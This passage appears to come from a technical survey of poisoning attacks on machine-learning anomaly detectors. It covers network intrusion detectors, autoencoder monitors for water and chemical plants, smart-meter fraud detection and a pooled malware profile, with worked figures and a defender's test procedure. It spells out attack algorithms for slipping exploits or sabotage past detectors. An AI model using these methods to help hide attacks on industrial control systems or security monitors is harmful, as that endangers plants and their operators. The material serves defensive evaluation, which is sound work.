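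More poison sometimes made this attack less successful. In one test, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the disguised malware's average distance from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues explain that the network had to tell the poisoned programs apart and ran out of room near the centre. The distance did not grow this way with a larger network on the same dataset, so a defender cannot rely on the effect.

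The defender in these tests retrained on the programs that looked most unfamiliar, and the experiments assumed that the attacker had supplied all of them. An attacker who sends 1 percent of all data may supply most of the unusual data, so a defender who selects training data for its novelty has to apply any cap on the attacker's share after the selection.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version of stop and restore for classifiers whose correct labels arrive late. The system retrains only if it has detected a change, has enough labels and has lost accuracy. It sends a fifth of new cases to the retrained model, then all of them, and returns to the old model if the new one performs worse or the input looks corrupted. After corruption, it needs 200 clean cases in a row before it can retrain. After an ordinary failure, it can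 retrain sooner if accuracy falls sharply.

The tests used 13 data streams and no attacker. The check for corrupted input caught 99.9 percent of blatant corruption but only 0.5 percent of a subtle kind, which still raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points. On the stream with subtle corruption, the system returned to an old model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but did worse overall than retraining whenever it detected a change. When retraining took few resources, removing both safeguards, the trial period and the return to old models, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. The full system did better on some streams when retraining took many resources.

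Such a trial would probably miss a targeted shift, because the displaced profile classifies nearly all ordinary traffic correctly. The system's check for corruption has a related weakness. Sadeghian and colleagues update the baseline only from data that pass the check, to keep corrupted data from moving it. But an attacker who stays just inside the check's limits can still move the baseline gradually, as with a centroid detector that learns from everything it accepts.

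The earlier example of two sites with identical traffic shows that better statistics alone cannot distinguish poisoning from a legitimate change. The defender also needs information from outside the data, such as a record of software releases or a manual check. If 15 percent of the new requests are poisoned, a random sample of 20 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 5 percent are poisoned, the defender has to read about 59 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and also has to recognise it. In Kloft and Laskov's practical attack, one possible sign is a body in a type of request that normally has none.

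## Testing a defended detector before relying on it

A defended detector combines an update rule, an estimator of the centre, filters, caps and a stop rule. Their combined effect is hard to calculate, so the defender has to attack a copy of the detector and measure the result. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a targeted shift because it barely changes how the detector handles traffic other than the attacker's target.

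### A test procedure

1. List the attacks that the detector must catch, train it on checked data, and measure each attack's margin.
2. Estimate the largest share of the training data that an attacker could supply.
3. For each attack on the list, simulate an attacker who knows the whole defence and tries to make the detector accept that attack.
4. Record the displacement towards the attack, the least poison that succeeds, and the false positive rate on clean data.
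5. Repeat the test with different training samples and judge the detector by its worst result.

Margins vary from one training sample to another, so the defender should plan for the smallest. If the detector accepts an attack even without poisoning, the defender needs a better detector before defending against poisoning. For the many detectors that have no centre or radius, the margin can be how far the attack's anomaly score lies above the alarm threshold, as a fraction of the threshold, and the displacement can be the fall in that score.

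The share in step 2 should be the attacker's share of the quietest window after any caps, because a daily average hides bursts.

Bhargava and Clifton, in *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, describe a suitable attacker for step 3, who can create fake data points but cannot change the attack itself. The attacker knows the training algorithm and some or all of the training data. A simple simulation picks the point closest to the target among those the defence accepts, submits it, lets the detector retrain, and repeats.

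The tester should try a range of poison amounts to find the smallest one that succeeds. More poison does not always help the attacker, as Yang and colleagues found with malware detectors, so a failure with 1,000 poison points does not rule out success with 100.

Repetition matters because the outcome depends partly on chance. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

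1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all five test runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is still 45 percent, and it takes 59 failures in a row to bring that bound below 5 percent. The bound accounts only for chance variation between runs of the same attack, so a more skilful attacker could still succeed every time.

### How average accuracy hides a targeted shift

Suppose a tester adds 100 poison points to 900 honest ones in the 256-feature version of the running example. All the poison lies on the boundary, but in random directions. The shifts mostly cancel out, and the centre moves by about

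√100 × r / 1,000 = 0.01 radii

The closest of the 20 exploits, ALT-N WebAdmin, has a margin of 0.058, so the detector still catches all of them. If the tester instead places all 100 points in the direction of ALT-N WebAdmin, the centre moves 0.1 radii and the detector accepts that exploit.

If the other 19 exploits lie at right angles to that direction, the shift moves the centre slightly further from them. The detector still catches 95 percent of the exploits, and its false positive rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.17 percent. These averages would look reassuring in a test report, even though the detector now misses the ALT-N WebAdmin exploit every time.

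### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

The 2026 study *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measured average accuracy in this way. Its data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore whose operators recorded both normal running and a series of staged attacks. The study contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records and treated them as normal.
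- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the centre of the clean data.
- Feature noise slightly altered some of the normal records.

None of these attacks was optimised. Even the similarity-targeted version followed a fixed rule that ignored how each record would affect the detector. The amount of poisoned data was 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the clean training data.

The following table gives results for eight of the detectors. A perfect F1 score is 1.

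| Detector | F1 on clean data | Attacks missed on clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (reconstructs sequences) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
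| Histogram detector | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were generally the most fragile. Random injection of 1 percent cut the F1 score of the angle-based detector to 0.305, of nearest neighbours to 0.335, and of the local outlier factor to 0.398. Feature noise made little difference, but the study tried only one noise level. The isolation forest did no worse when poisoned, but it had already missed 42 percent of attacks on clean data.

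The test may have been unusually hard on detectors that compare a record with its neighbours. The study split the attack records at random between training and testing, and SWaT has one record per second, so the contaminated training data probably contained near-copies of attack records in the test set. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five near-copies are enough to make an attack look normal.

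For other detectors, the test may have been too easy. PCA was among the most stable, but the study did not test it against anything like the chaff that defeated it in the ANTIDOTE experiments.

### Estimating the least poison that succeeds

In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, Bhargava (2019) estimated the minimum number of poison samples an attacker would need to hide an attack from DBSCAN, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine. Bhargava checked these estimates against the number of samples needed to hide actual anomalies in standard test datasets. The estimates were meant to let a defender judge in advance whether a method is robust enough to be worth using.

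A very small number of poison records can hide an attack from a detector that relies on density. In the study of 11 detectors, the local outlier factor compared each record with its 20 nearest neighbours. About 20 tightly packed poison records next to an attack would give it neighbours of similar density, so the attack would no longer stand out.

Defeating DBSCAN can take even less poison. In the 256-feature example, suppose it accepts any request within 22σ of a "core" request, one with at least nine others within 22σ. This rule accepts nearly all honest requests. The WebDAV exploit lies 21.5σ from the centre, and practically no honest request lies within 22σ of it, so DBSCAN flags it.

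The attacker now sends one request 16σ from the centre, on the line towards the exploit. About a quarter of the honest requests are within 22σ of it, so DBSCAN treats it as a core request. The exploit is 5.5σ further along the line, so DBSCAN accepts it. Against a centroid detector with a window of 1,000, the attacker would have needed at least 166 poison requests. Both methods catch the exploit before poisoning, so a test on clean data would not reveal this difference.

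Bhargava also developed a method that could detect poisoning from the drift it causes, but the method made the anomaly detector perform worse.

### Autoencoders that watch a water plant

An industrial control system reads sensors, such as a tank's level gauge, and operates pumps and valves in response. An attacker who falsifies the level can make the controller overflow the tank or run it dry. Many detectors for such attacks use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error suggests an attack:

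error at time t = the largest difference, over all sensors, between the reported and reconstructed values

The detector raises an alarm if this error stays above a threshold for several time steps in a row.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could poison such a detector while it kept retraining on new data. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could falsify only the sensor readings, and the controller and the detector received the same false values. The detector learned only from data that had raised no alarm. The poison also had to leave the detector working normally on clean data, because a burst of false alarms would reveal the attack.

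The simpler of the two attack algorithms moves the poison gradually from normal readings towards the attack:

1. Start with a normal sequence of readings.
2. Try a sequence halfway between the current one and the attack.
3. If it raises an alarm, try a smaller step. Otherwise, add it to the training data, retrain, and continue from there with a larger step.
4. Stop when the detector accepts the attack or the steps become negligible.

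The second algorithm, back-gradient optimisation, runs the network's training backwards to calculate how a change in the poison would have altered the trained network. It then changes the poison in the direction that most reduces the error on the attack. Each round took about 67 seconds in this study, compared with just over one second for interpolation.

Neither poisoning algorithm could hide any of ten SWaT attacks at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the attacks smaller, four went unnoticed, including one that the detector missed even without poisoning. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where the normal range of readings is 1, blocked that one, and adding two related sensors to the model blocked the other three. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated" and are more robust than neural networks for images or malware.

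Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported a less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They used both algorithms on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank's level. Interpolation hid all seven attacks when the detector examined two time steps at once, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30.

Some of these attacks needed only one poisoned sequence, and none needed more than 39. The two studies scaled the data, trained the network and reconstructed the attacks differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. The failed attacks in the first study were not strong evidence that the detectors were safe.

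The later study also tested three defences and recalculated the poison for each setting, as step 3 of the procedure requires. Lowering the threshold increased the amount of poison attacks needed and eventually stopped them. On SWaT, the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

Using longer sequences usually had a similar effect and lowered the average F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40 readings.

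The third defence ran two detectors in parallel, one covering two time steps and the other 22, and raised an alarm if either did. On artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took eight poisoned sequences against the first detector alone, five against the second, and 62 against both together. Hiding an attack of size 0.4 took five, three and 12.

### Trying more than one attack

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to recordings from two water distribution systems, BATADAL, which is a simulation, and WADI, a physical testbed. With 30 time steps, interpolation succeeded on BATADAL with eight poisoned sequences, while back-gradient optimisation failed. On WADI, interpolation failed and back-gradient optimisation succeeded with 32 poisoned sequences. A tester using only one of the algorithms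 would have wrongly judged one of the detectors safe.

The study also tested attackers who did not know everything about the detector. They prepared poison for a network trained with ordinary gradient descent, then used it on networks trained with Momentum or Adam instead. The paper's text gives success rates of 40 and 28 percent respectively, but these seem too low given the accompanying table. Of the 16 cases in the table where the poison worked on the original network, it also worked in 13 against Momentum and nine against Adam.

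In 70 tests, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, which is a different type of neural network. It did reduce the convolutional network's error on the attack about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's. Keeping the type of network secret helped the defender in these tests, but an attacker who discovered the type could design poison for it.

### Poisoning a plant that reacts

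Tests on recorded data cannot show how a plant would react to poisoned readings. Controllers in a working plant respond to false readings, and their responses can reveal the poison or cause an emergency shutdown before the attacker is ready. The 2022 study therefore also used a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers often use to test control methods. The attacker falsified one sensor and aimed to shut the plant down without warning.

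The same attack could succeed or fail depending on its timing, and the plant shut down more readily after poisoning. The attacker used two extra models to deal with this. The first predicted how the other sensors would respond to each false reading, so that the attacker could design poison that avoided alarms there too. The second predicted the probability of a shutdown. The attacker injected poison only when this was low, typically below 0.4, and launched the attack only when it exceeded 0.8.

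All four attacks succeeded, with these results:

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator. The group used only interpolation here because the simulated plant's reactions made back-gradient optimisation too unpredictable.

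### Smart meters and the price of robustness

A test should also record how a defence performs when nobody is attacking. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) studied a detector for false electricity readings, using three years of data from 200 homes. The ratio between two kinds of average of the homes' consumption is normally stable, and the detector learns upper and lower alarm limits from past deviations.

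The tests covered two kinds of poisoning. In one, the attacker had access to the stored deviations and used gradients to choose which to alter. In the other, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and falsified readings from a random group of meters. Even this cruder attack could widen both limits at once. Falsely low readings during three months of one year reduced the expected ratio, so genuine readings from the same months of another year looked unusually high.

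Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the damage as the money a utility loses while an attack goes undetected. If 120 meters each under-report by an average of 100 watts, the loss at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour is

120 × 0.1 kW × 24 h × $0.12 = $34.56 a day

or about $3,110 over 90 days.

The defence changed the loss function the detector uses to learn its limits. With Cauchy loss, a distant point's pull on the limit fades as the point moves further away, instead of staying constant as with the Huber estimator. Cauchy loss did at least as well as the alternatives at reducing the damage from both kinds of poisoning.

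Without any poisoning, however, the detector raised a false alarm about every 45 days with Cauchy loss, but only about once a year with the standard absolute or squared losses. The gradient-based attacker also chose targets using the original detector's loss function. An attacker who knew about the Cauchy loss could choose alterations that still influence training, so the tests may overstate how well Cauchy loss protects the detector.

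### A profile pooled from many computers

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested defences for a detector at the security company F-Secure. It learns which programs normally start which others by adding up counts from many customers' computers. Leaving out small corrections, the score for a pair of programs is

score = (pair's share of all launches) / (parent's share × child's share)

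where the parent is the program that starts the child. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose the pool contains a million launches. A word processor is the parent in 10,000 of them, and a command shell is the child in 20,000. If the two were unrelated, the word processor would start the shell about 200 times. It does so only twice, giving a score of 0.01. An attacker who controls one computer then reports 198 more such launches, just 0.02 percent of the data, and the score rises to 0.97.

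F-Secure's defence summarises each computer's contribution with a few features, then fits an elliptic envelope, an ellipse drawn around the bulk of the contributions using a robust estimate of their covariance. It discards any contribution outside the ellipse. In the tests, it stopped poison better than medians, trimmed means and two other methods, and kept the pooled profile more useful.

Medians and trimmed means performed poorly because computers differ widely in what they run. Most pairs of programs occur on only a few computers, so a few compromised computers can outnumber the honest ones that report a given pair. Normalising the contributions made some attacks easier because it reduced the influence of honest computers with large contributions. AUROR, a clustering method, wrongly rejected many honest contributions when there was little or no poison.

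Marchal and colleagues recommend studying concrete attacks, then choosing features that separate the poisoned data they produce from honest data. This helps against the attacks studied, but testing on those same attacks is biased in the defence's favour. An attacker who knew the features could try to design contributions that stay inside the ellipse, much as filter-aware poisoning stays inside a sphere.

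### What theorems, simulations and recordings can show

A theorem covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including ones that nobody has thought of. Kloft and Laskov's limit on displacement holds for any placement of the poison, but it assumes that honest data keep averaging to the original centre, so it no longer applies as it stands if traffic changes. A theorem can also be too loose to help, like RandEigen's guarantee, which allows a bias of more than six radii.

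Recordings contain the skewed and irregular data that theorems often leave out. But they cannot respond to an attack, which matters most when the detector monitors a controlled process. On recorded Tennessee Eastman signals, interpolation usually needed only one or two poisoned sequences against a detector that used 22 time steps. In the simulated plant, it needed at least four against a detector that used 20. The attacks were not matched in size, but the difference suggests that recordings can make poisoning look easier than it is.

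Simulations can react, and a tester can safely repeat a dangerous attack in them thousands of times. But they include only what their designers thought to model. For example, the simulated traffic in the ANTIDOTE tests had no long-term change that could hide slow poisoning.

In both simulations and recordings, a successful attack demonstrates a weakness under the tested conditions, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor. Theorems and experiments are therefore most useful together, because a theorem can give a share of poisoned data below which no attack should work, and an experiment can find a share at which one does. For the WebDAV exploit, Kloft and Laskov calculated a critical share of 15.2 percent, and their attack succeeded at 16 percent, which leaves little room for a better attack on the same detector. When the gap between the two shares is wide, the defender should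 plan for an attacker who does much better than the simulated one.

None of these experiments shows how often criminals poison deployed anomaly detectors. The spammers who tried to mislead Gmail's filter were attacking a classifier rather than an anomaly detector, and the forum attacks that Anagram learned as normal traffic were not intended to poison it.

A defender can test under more realistic conditions by running a second copy of the detector on live traffic and poisoning only that copy. The copy retrains on the same daily changes in traffic as the original, but nobody relies on its alarms. Margins change as the profile does, so the defender should repeat the test regularly, and always after changing a filter or the features.
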